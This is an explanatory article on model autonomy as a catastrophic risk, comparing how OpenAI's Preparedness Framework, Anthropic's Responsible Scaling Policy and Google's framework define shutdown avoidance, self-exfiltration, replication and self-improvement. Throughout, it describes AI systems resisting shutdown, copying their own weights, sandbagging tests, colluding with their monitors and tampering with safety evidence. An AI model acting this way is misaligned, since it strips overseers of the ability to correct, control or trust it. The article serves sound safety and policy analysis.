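# Model autonomy as a catastrophic risk: AI systems that avoid shutdown or improve themselves

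## What model autonomy is and how it came to be treated as a catastrophic risk

Model autonomy is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue a goal through many steps without human direction. Since 2023, AI developers and governments have listed it, or abilities that depend on it, as a possible source of catastrophe, alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The worry covers a system's ability to work unsupervised for long periods, avoid shutdown, survive and copy itself outside its developer's control, and speed up AI research, including research on itself. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, roughly defined a catastrophe in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model causes directly and that would not have happened without it.

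### From language model to agent

A language model on its own produces text. A parent planning a weekend at the coast with two children can ask it which trains run on Friday evening, but the parent still has to do the booking. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, working in a loop. Software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, gives it a goal ("book the trip for under £400"). The model issues a command, such as opening a railway's web page, and the software carries it out and feeds the result back as new text. The model then issues the next command, and the loop continues until the job is done or has failed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes agents in much the same way and adds memory to the usual tools. Because an agent acts on its own output,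 it may have paid for the wrong tickets before the parent can notice the mistake.

Capability is what a model can do if it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. The booking agent can surely type a false age for a twelve-year-old to get the fare for small children. Whether it does so when the correct fare exceeds the budget is a separate question that needs its own test. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) based their testing scheme on this distinction, with one family of tests for dangerous capabilities and another for the propensity to apply them harmfully. They expected the propensity tests to be harder to build. One success is enough to show that a capability exists, but assurance about behaviour has to hold across every setting the system will meet. They also noted that a model's statement that it does not object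 to shutdown is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent one.

Harms also differ in whose purpose they serve. In misuse, a person directs the model to cause harm, as when a hotel owner sets the same booking agent to fill a competitor's rooms with false reservations. In misalignment, the model pursues something that its developer and user did not want. The false age on the child's ticket is a small example, provided the parent never asked for it. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can arise. The stated goal may be a poor stand-in for the intended one, as "under £400" is for "an honest booking I can afford". Or the model may learn the wrong general lesson from training. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old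 spot.

A misaligned system may still be controllable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, since other safety measures may hold an unaligned system in check. For example, a parent who spots the false age can cancel the ticket, and the harm stays small as long as cancelling works.

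### Two routes from autonomy to catastrophe

OpenAI (2023) gave two reasons for making model autonomy a risk category in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The first is that autonomy lets people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to changes and evades attempts to shut it down. The second is that autonomy is a "prerequisite" for acquiring resources, for self-improvement and for self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that define the model) out of its developer's systems. Most later discussion follows one of these two lines of argument.

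When people use an AI system to cause harm, its autonomy makes the operation hard to stop. If the hotel owner used an ordinary script to make the false reservations, the competitor could block the card or change the booking form, and the script would fail. An agent could read the error message, open another account and continue. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, illustrates how this could happen on a catastrophic scale. In its example, a terrorist group or rogue state releases a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, built around a capable model. The worm tricks people and exploits software flaws. It grows to millions of copies and carries out cybercrime or misinformation campaigns, and with even a few human supporters it might be impractical to shut down. METR did not forecast when this might happen.

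The other route needs no ill intent. Suppose the parent falls ill and tells the agent to stop. An agent whose working goal is a completed booking could treat the instruction as an obstacle, like a sold-out train, and keep a second reservation where the parent will not look. According to an old theoretical argument, almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to avoid shutdown. If a system with far greater abilities and far wider access did so, the result would be loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of the term and found no consensus. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for severe cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

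Bengio and colleagues argue that those severe cases require a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Opportunity matters because a model working as a booking agent with a prepaid card can do little damage whatever its propensity, while the same model could do much more with administrator rights over a company's cloud servers. The propensity can come from misalignment or from someone who deliberately instructs the system to escape control, whether out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. When it comes from such an instruction, the two routes overlap.

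Self-improvement belongs to this second route, though it works differently. If AI systems carry out the research that produces better AI systems, development could run faster than people can test and oversee the results. OpenAI wrote that a model able to do AI research fully autonomously could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement speeds up the next. Development could outpace oversight even if the systems followed their instructions at every step.

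Experts disagree about how seriously to take the second route. Bengio and colleagues report that some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experiments have not settled the dispute. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, among them self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Most of the findings pointed towards the risk, but they came from artificial settings that may not resemble real use. Only two studies covered replication, and they disagreed. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that their sample leans towards striking results, because they chose studies partly for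 their influence, which makes their modest verdict more telling. However, the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2025, so neither assessment covers the systems of 2026.

### An enabling ability on a list of weapons

Autonomy by itself does not cause harm in the way that biological weapons kill people or cyberattacks shut down the systems people depend on. An AI agent exercises autonomy when it books a family weekend without help, and also when it runs a fraud for a month. It is fair to ask why such an ability is listed as a danger.

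Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, most of them, by their own account, offensive ones such as cyber-offence, manipulation and the acquisition of weapons. The others include long-horizon planning, which means making and adapting plans with many dependent steps, and AI development, which includes building new AI systems that have dangerous capabilities of their own. Self-proliferation, also on the list, covers breaking out of the local computing environment, earning money, using it to rent computing power and running many other AI systems. They deliberately left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, even though these could be relevant to harm. One could reasonably argue that long-horizon planning is also a generally useful skill and should have been left out. The best argument for including it is that the riskiest scenarios, on their account, combine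 several dangerous capabilities, and a system would need planning to coordinate them over weeks of work.

OpenAI justified its own list similarly, describing its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" that any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision would require. On this view, a category belongs on the list if it is a necessary step towards harm, even if it is not harmful in itself.

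This difference affects which safeguards are needed, as two examples from METR show. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, METR reasoned, the developer must prevent users from getting that help and protect the weights from theft. A developer that did both could still offer the model for uses such as medical research. METR's second example was autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, obtain resources and adjust to countermeasures without human help. For this, METR asked for security strong enough to stop the weights leaving by any means, including theft "potentially even by the model itself", and in the longer run for assurance that the model is aligned. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against people who want to build weapons, but it does much less when nobody has made a harmful request. Developers might try to remove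 knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but they cannot easily remove a model's autonomous abilities, because customers buy agents to work on tasks unsupervised.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that avoids the uncertainty about propensity by treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This is prudent while tests of propensity remain weak. It also means that a model can be classed as highly dangerous because its capabilities have improved, even if no one has seen it misbehave.

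### How autonomy entered policy in 2023

The paper by Shevlane and colleagues appeared in May 2023, with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. By then, ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

Two months later, in July 2023, the idea appeared in a government document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out voluntary commitments by several AI companies. The companies promised to "red-team" their models, or deliberately probe them for dangerous behaviour, and to give significant attention to a list of areas. The list includes biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of tool use, and bias and discrimination. One line covers the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'".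 The document doesn't define this capacity, and the companies didn't say what level of copying would count as dangerous or what they would do if they found it. The commitments on particular models also covered only those more powerful overall than any then released, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The first responsible scaling policies supplied some of what was missing. Anthropic's took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR, which Anthropic credited with originating the approach, published its general account of such policies a week later. Anthropic named two sources of catastrophic risk: misuse, and "autonomy and replication", which it thought could lead to catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse" the systems. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American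 laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A model would reach the third level either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic offered only an early guess at the fourth level, which included a model able to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, though focused human effort could still stop it. OpenAI's framework followed in December, with autonomy as one of four categories, each with its own scale from low to critical.

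### What a capability threshold is for

Each of these policies sets capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A threshold is meant to settle in advance which evidence triggers which precaution. METR thought this could help people who disagree about AI agree on a rule. Someone who expects disaster and someone who thinks the fear is premature can both accept that development should halt if accurate tests find a dangerous ability and continue if they do not. In METR's view, a complete policy states the limits, the protections in place, the testing procedure and the response to a bad result, and it gives outsiders some way to check that the company is following it. When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it compared the idea to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale.

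Anthropic's first version describes how the mechanism would work during training, when a model's abilities are still growing. The company would test the model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them about a sixfold increase before it reached the level that worried the company. A model that narrowly passed one round could therefore go through another fourfold increase before the next round and still be below that level. If a model failed a test, training could continue only if the security measures for the next level were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious or the danger was real.

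The scheme depends on its tests, and METR acknowledged that the science behind them was very new. It said a test might miss a real danger, or raise so many false alarms that people began to ignore it. METR also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones continued. Autonomy adds another difficulty, because the highest biosafety levels cover organisms that scientists have studied, whereas the upper AI levels described systems that nobody had yet built. Anthropic admitted that it was "building the airplane while flying it", and has since changed much of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July of that year, now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and rules for risk reports. The notes on safety levels are in an appendix.

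## OpenAI's model autonomy category and its division in 2025

OpenAI's 2023 model autonomy category ranged from models that carry out a single command to models that could set off an intelligence explosion. In April 2025 the company divided the category and kept formal thresholds only for AI self-improvement. It no longer rated the ability to survive and replicate, which alone had been enough for the worst rating. The change has practical consequences because OpenAI's rules for releasing a model and training it further depend on its rating.

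### The four levels of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave a reason for each threshold on its scale. The company called the thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

At the Low level, a model can take discrete actions, such as looking up a train timetable, when someone explicitly tells it to. OpenAI saw little danger here because the model only helps with single steps, and people can generally see each step and understand its result.

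A model could reach Medium in two ways. One was to reliably complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by starting a rented server on Amazon's cloud or finishing a job on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. The other was to carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial code repository, using ordinary software and basic scaffolding. OpenAI reasoned that solving such tasks takes a strong understanding of programming and a moderate ability to cope with real-world errors. This explains the coding condition well enough but does little to explain why acquiring resources should matter.

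The High level was about AI research. A model had to carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a codebase that a company uses, and the work had to be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that trains a new model on highly diverse data to make it better at editing code. A model that could do this would speed up AI research immediately. OpenAI rated this below Critical because one such success does not show that the model can sustain improvements, and because the model would still depend on computing power that others control.

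For Critical, any one of three abilities was enough:

- The model can survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit, with minimal human instruction, which OpenAI explained as nobody listing explicit approaches for it.
- The model can self-exfiltrate past the security in force at the time.
- The model can conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a twofold improvement in compute efficiency, so that the same result needs half the computing power.

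The definition lists these abilities as alternatives, but they have little in common. Halving the cost of training requires scientific judgement, while surviving in the wild mostly requires accounts, payments and persistence. Self-exfiltration depends on OpenAI's defences as well as the model's abilities, so the company could in principle have lowered a model's rating from Critical on that criterion by improving its own security.

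OpenAI also gave separate reasons for considering self-replication and autonomous research dangerous. A model that had replicated or escaped would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. It could probably also make unified plans across very different kinds of work, from typing Linux commands to managing jobs on Fiverr. Autonomous research could set off an intelligence explosion.

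The High level covered only research, so a model that got steadily better at replicating itself would have gone straight from Medium to Critical, without first reaching a level at which OpenAI would have had to start preparing.

### What the 2023 levels required

OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, without safeguards and then with them. The pre-mitigation rating was meant to capture the worst case the company knew how to produce, including versions of the model fine-tuned for a particular misuse. Testers would repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. They would run the same tests with the safeguards in place for the post-mitigation rating.

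OpenAI could deploy only models rated Medium or below after mitigation, though it noted that limiting access to trusted parties might count as a mitigation. It could continue developing only models rated High or below after mitigation, except for work that makes a model safer. If a model was rated High before mitigation, the company also had to harden its security against exfiltration. If the rating was Critical, it also wanted dependable evidence that the model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions.

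OpenAI's rules were supposed to apply before a model reached a given risk level. In one of the company's hypothetical cases, staff discover a much better prompting technique and realise that a model will reach Critical for cybersecurity within six months, when its training finishes. OpenAI then stops developing the model until it has measures that would hold the risk at High.

A sample scorecard, with placeholders instead of real results, showed how the double rating might work for autonomy. Before mitigation, the hypothetical model could buy extra server space when given extensive scaffolding, so it was rated Medium. After mitigation, it failed the same test and was rated Low. Other sample tests covered freelance jobs, long research-engineering tasks and attempts to breach the defences around the model's own weights.

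The problem with this method is that a safeguarded model may refuse to buy a server when a tester simply asks, but do it for someone who asks more cleverly. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safeguards mostly work against plain requests, but users can get around them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. OpenAI had come to the same view by then. In 2025 it called the approach "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard directly.

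### The five criteria and the split

Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. It has two kinds of category. OpenAI measures the capabilities in its Tracked Categories for each deployment that the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. In its Research Categories, it works on threat models (accounts of how a capability would lead to harm) and on better tests. A capability belongs in a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

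- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available without frontier AI, for which OpenAI suggests 2021 as a reference year.
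- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category and removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium capability levels, which it said had no operational role. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and that Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

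In 2025, OpenAI divided its model autonomy category into AI self-improvement, which it tracks, and two Research Categories, Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. A model has Long-range Autonomy if it can carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. If the attack depends on tricking people, the model must also be able to trick them. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. The definition applies whether the model was instructed to do these things or acted on its own initiative.

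OpenAI therefore places resisting shutdown in a Research Category, as one part of a larger ability. The new text is more explicit about it than the 2023 text, which mentioned evading shutdown in the general case for tracking autonomy and in the reasons for the Critical level, but not in the definition of any level. However, OpenAI sets no High or Critical threshold for it. Two other Research Categories cover related behaviour. Sandbagging means performing differently on a safety or capability test than under real conditions, which makes the test invalid. Undermining Safeguards includes a model deceiving its overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it and planting weaknesses in safeguard code. OpenAI lists propensity as well as ability for both categories.

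Self-exfiltration no longer has its own entry. The closest text is under cybersecurity, where OpenAI warns about models that combine hacking skill with long-range autonomy. Such a model could get past sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software) and monitoring, which would damage the company's ability to track every other risk.

OpenAI gave two reasons for separating self-improvement. First, it saw a distinct risk that AI capabilities could accelerate rapidly in a way that is hard to track, with severe and unpredictable consequences. It considered this risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Second, it uses different tests for self-improvement than for autonomy or replication. OpenAI said the threat models for the abilities it moved to research were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny of a Tracked Category, but that those abilities could qualify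 later.

### The thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving each of the company's researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline.

Critical means that the model is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of "the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of an improvement that takes four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

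Both thresholds differ in kind from those of 2023. The High threshold used to describe a piece of work that the model could do, and now describes the model's effect on a whole research staff. The Critical threshold is also higher. OpenAI's earlier example of Critical research ability was a model finding and validating a single twofold efficiency gain without help, which a system could do while still being far from a superhuman scientist.

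Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed these changes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) and first questioned the baseline. He thought OpenAI's models would already have been very close to High in April 2025 if the baseline had been its researchers in 2021 instead of 2024. The choice of 2024 looks a little odd, since elsewhere in the framework OpenAI gives 2021 as the reference year for deciding whether a risk is net new.

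Mowshowitz's objection to the lagging indicator is more serious. If "several months" means three and each generation takes four weeks, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations of models before it could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. He expected at least four, because each new model would help build the next. He acknowledged that the lagging indicator is only a backstop. The leading indicator is supposed to give early warning, but OpenAI attached no number to it. Both indicators are also hard to measure.

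If a model reaches High for self-improvement, OpenAI's guidelines call for security controls, such as layered defences, tight limits on who can access the weights, continuous monitoring and independent audits. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it published version 2.

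Other categories bring more obligations at High. A model at that level for biology or chemistry also needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For cybersecurity, OpenAI adds safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI said it requires less at High for self-improvement because it treats that threshold mainly as a warning that acceleration may be starting. By then, the company should have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical.

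Stein-Perlman found the High threshold reasonable, since he did not think models below it were frightening. But he tentatively wished that using a model that reached it inside the company would trigger safeguards against misalignment. That seems right, because a model that speeds up AI research works inside the developer, close to the training code and computing clusters. Controls designed to stop theft of the weights only partly protect against a model that misuses its legitimate access. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so the concern now applies to an actual model.

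### Two imagined models under both versions

Two invented models with opposite strengths show what the revision changed.

Model A is good at keeping itself running. When someone gives it a copy of its weights and a one-line instruction to do this, it opens accounts with cloud providers, starts copies of itself, pays the bills with freelance translation work and moves elsewhere when a provider closes an account. It is poor at research, and can fix a bug in training code only if someone describes the bug first.

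Without help, Model B finds and validates a new training method that halves the computing power needed for a given result. But when asked to rent a server, it stops as soon as the provider asks for a phone number.

Under the 2023 framework, both models are Critical, Model A because it can survive and replicate, and Model B because it can do autonomous research. OpenAI would have needed to bring each down to High through mitigations before continuing development, and to Medium before release.

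The 2025 framework treats them differently. Model A is below High for self-improvement, and replication has no thresholds. The potential response that OpenAI lists for replication is to make it a Tracked Category, which would not by itself restrict Model A. It is doubtful that Model A even fits the new definition of replication, which includes illegal acts and severe harm. The 2023 definition required only that a model could survive profitably and replicate with little instruction.

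Model B probably reaches High but not Critical. Halving training costs once falls short of producing a new generation of models every four weeks, and success on one problem doesn't show that the system is a superhuman scientist. Reaching High still depends on how much Model B helps OpenAI's researchers across all their work, though a system this strong would presumably help a good deal.

| | Model A: strong at replication, weak at research | Model B: strong at research, weak at replication |
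|---|---|---|
| Rating in 2023 | Critical | Critical |
| Consequence in 2023 | No further development until mitigated to High; no release until mitigated to Medium | The same |
| Rating in 2025 | Below High for self-improvement; no rating for replication | Probably High for self-improvement |
| Consequence in 2025 | No restriction based on replication; OpenAI may convert the category to a tracked one | Security controls, and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release |

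Small changes to the scenario could change how the models are classified. If Model A broke into servers instead of renting them, the cybersecurity thresholds might apply. If it reached High for cybersecurity, OpenAI would need safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. If Model B repeated its success across a whole research programme for months, it would be Critical under either version. If Model A could replicate only by following a detailed plan written by someone else, it would not have met the 2023 definition of Critical either, and would have been at Medium because of the gap in the old scale.

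### The dispute over demoting replication

Mowshowitz agreed that self-improvement, autonomy and replication make sense as distinct threats, but he objected to the demotion. He thought autonomy was emerging rapidly and pointed to RepliBench, a set of replication tests published the same week, as a sign that models were close to replicating on their own, so he rejected the claim that the threat was too immature to track. He also argued that the need for more research does not make a risk smaller. He suggested that where OpenAI cannot yet measure an ability, it could judge it qualitatively and treat the model as High if it suspects the ability might be at High or Critical.

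He proposed that OpenAI restore the 2023 wording, so that a model able to survive and replicate profitably without explicit approaches from a person would count as Critical. A model that could do so only with explicit approaches would count as High. This would also close the gap in the old scale, since the imagined model that needs a written plan would now have a level.

OpenAI's position has more substance than the word "mature" suggests. Its definition of Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers severe harm that a model could cause "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". The phrase is awkward, and Mowshowitz first took it to mean that the model could not use those capabilities to replicate, until someone assured him that it meant something else. OpenAI most likely wants to avoid counting the same danger twice. A self-copying model that killed thousands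 of people would probably do so through a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and OpenAI already has thresholds for those. It is harder to describe how copying alone would cause harm on that scale, and a category without a clear path to harm fails the plausibility criterion.

However, the same reasoning would count against tracking self-improvement, since faster research does not kill anyone directly either. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because capabilities might advance faster than oversight, to the point where people lose control of the system. In 2023 it similarly said that a model which had replicated or escaped would be very difficult to control. It is hard to see why loss of control would be less severe when it follows from copying than when it follows from rapid research. OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria replication failed, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would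 lead it to track replication again.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is to the criteria themselves, which require OpenAI to name a path to harm and find a way to measure it before acting. He thinks this approach is "doomed" against systems that may find paths nobody has thought of. The 2023 framework had a separate category for unknown unknowns, which version 2 removed. Mowshowitz regretted the removal, while Stein-Perlman welcomed it, saying that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Both have a point. A company cannot test for a danger that nobody has described, but it can leave a safety margin, and Stein-Perlman complained that version 2 mentions no such margin for its capability tests.

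Stein-Perlman was friendlier to the revision overall. He thought its structure was more sensible than before, welcomed the Research Categories, and credited OpenAI with addressing misalignment during internal use, which had received a single sentence in 2023. But he found it hard to tell when the misalignment safeguards apply. A High rating in Cybersecurity clearly seems to trigger them. The entry for Long-range Autonomy goes further and describes a report on misalignment safeguards for a model at High or Critical in any Tracked Category, but OpenAI calls this a "potential response". It is also unclear when, or whether, OpenAI will measure the abilities in its Research Categories, and it promises to publish capability evaluations only for the Tracked Categories.

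Long-range Autonomy also matters because OpenAI lists five claims that could show a misaligned model to be safe enough, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, including the harmful one. As agents improve, OpenAI can no longer make that claim and has to rely on evidence that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the access to do harm. Stein-Perlman doubted the evidence OpenAI proposed for the model's values and obedience, much of which came from testing behaviour. A model that took catastrophic actions only rarely might take none during the tests and some after release.

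Both reviewers, Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman, also doubted that the framework binds OpenAI and saw it mainly as an indication of the company's intentions. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions and can act without the group, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, find that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer.

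### Revisions after April 2025

In version 2, OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and said it expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical. But when OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, it still cited the April 2025 framework.

By then, OpenAI had already said that the text needed to change. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured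 safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In May, it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. That document has risk tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses the model under the three Tracked Categories of 2025, which do not include replication.

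Some of OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its written categories. Since August, it has required its new monitoring system for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol, regardless of the model's self-improvement rating. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The requirement covers part of what Stein-Perlman had asked for, though it still sets no threshold for how much ability to replicate is too much.

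## How other developers and the law define these risks

Anthropic stopped treating replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards in October 2024, six months before OpenAI moved it to a Research Category. Google's current framework has no threshold for it. Anthropic and Google both have thresholds for AI research and for models that could work against the people overseeing them. The rules in Europe and California start from the risk of people losing control of a model, and OpenAI wrote a separate framework in 2026 to comply with them.

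### Anthropic's two autonomy thresholds

The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". Previously, reaching the threshold had been enough to put a model at the third AI Safety Level. Under the new version, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically have to apply them. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at that level called for the third level's protections.

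The same version introduced a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic worried that such models could bring advances faster than it could evaluate them, and thought they might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two, with a lower level for fully automating entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress.

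The lower level soon became hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern autonomy.

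Anthropic calls one of these risks "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, if they were directed towards that goal. In the near term, Anthropic is mainly concerned with systems inside AI companies, which could manipulate how their successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The threshold therefore depends on a model's job as well as its ability. For example, a booking agent with a prepaid card would fall well short of it.

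The other threshold is automated research and development "in key domains", such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, and considers the threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the previous rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

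The doubling is more demanding than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress. The pace to be doubled is also the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

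In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that AI merely keeping progress at its existing pace would not count as dramatic acceleration, since the trend might continue. For example, if a chip shortage would have slowed progress to threefold a year and AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold, the threshold would not be met, even though AI was responsible for most of the progress. This suits Anthropic's aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement. It is less useful for noticing that a company has come to depend on AI systems for its research, which matters for oversight even at a steady pace. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

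Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and plans to use them to describe its systems' abilities, propensities and monitoring for high-stakes misalignment. The reports also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Its plans for automated research are much more extensive and include central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. At least one outside expert would review the resulting report.

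Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. A developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that even state-backed attackers and its own chief executive could not use its models to cause catastrophic harm, and that the models are unlikely to cause it on their own. By then AI systems may be producing much of the safety evidence, so analysts should account for the possibility that those systems have manipulated it.

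However, Anthropic no longer promises to meet these standards regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful companies pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a strong case for safety and it has not yet matched them. In a close race with even one careless competitor, crossing the threshold brings more monitoring and reporting but no obligation to stop, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

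### Google's levels for stealth and AI research

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs the Gemini models, which Google DeepMind develops. Version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026 and was still the latest version in late September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

The main thresholds in Google's framework are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment. The April version added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant but not severe" harm. Google does not give a number of deaths or an amount of damage for either degree of harm.

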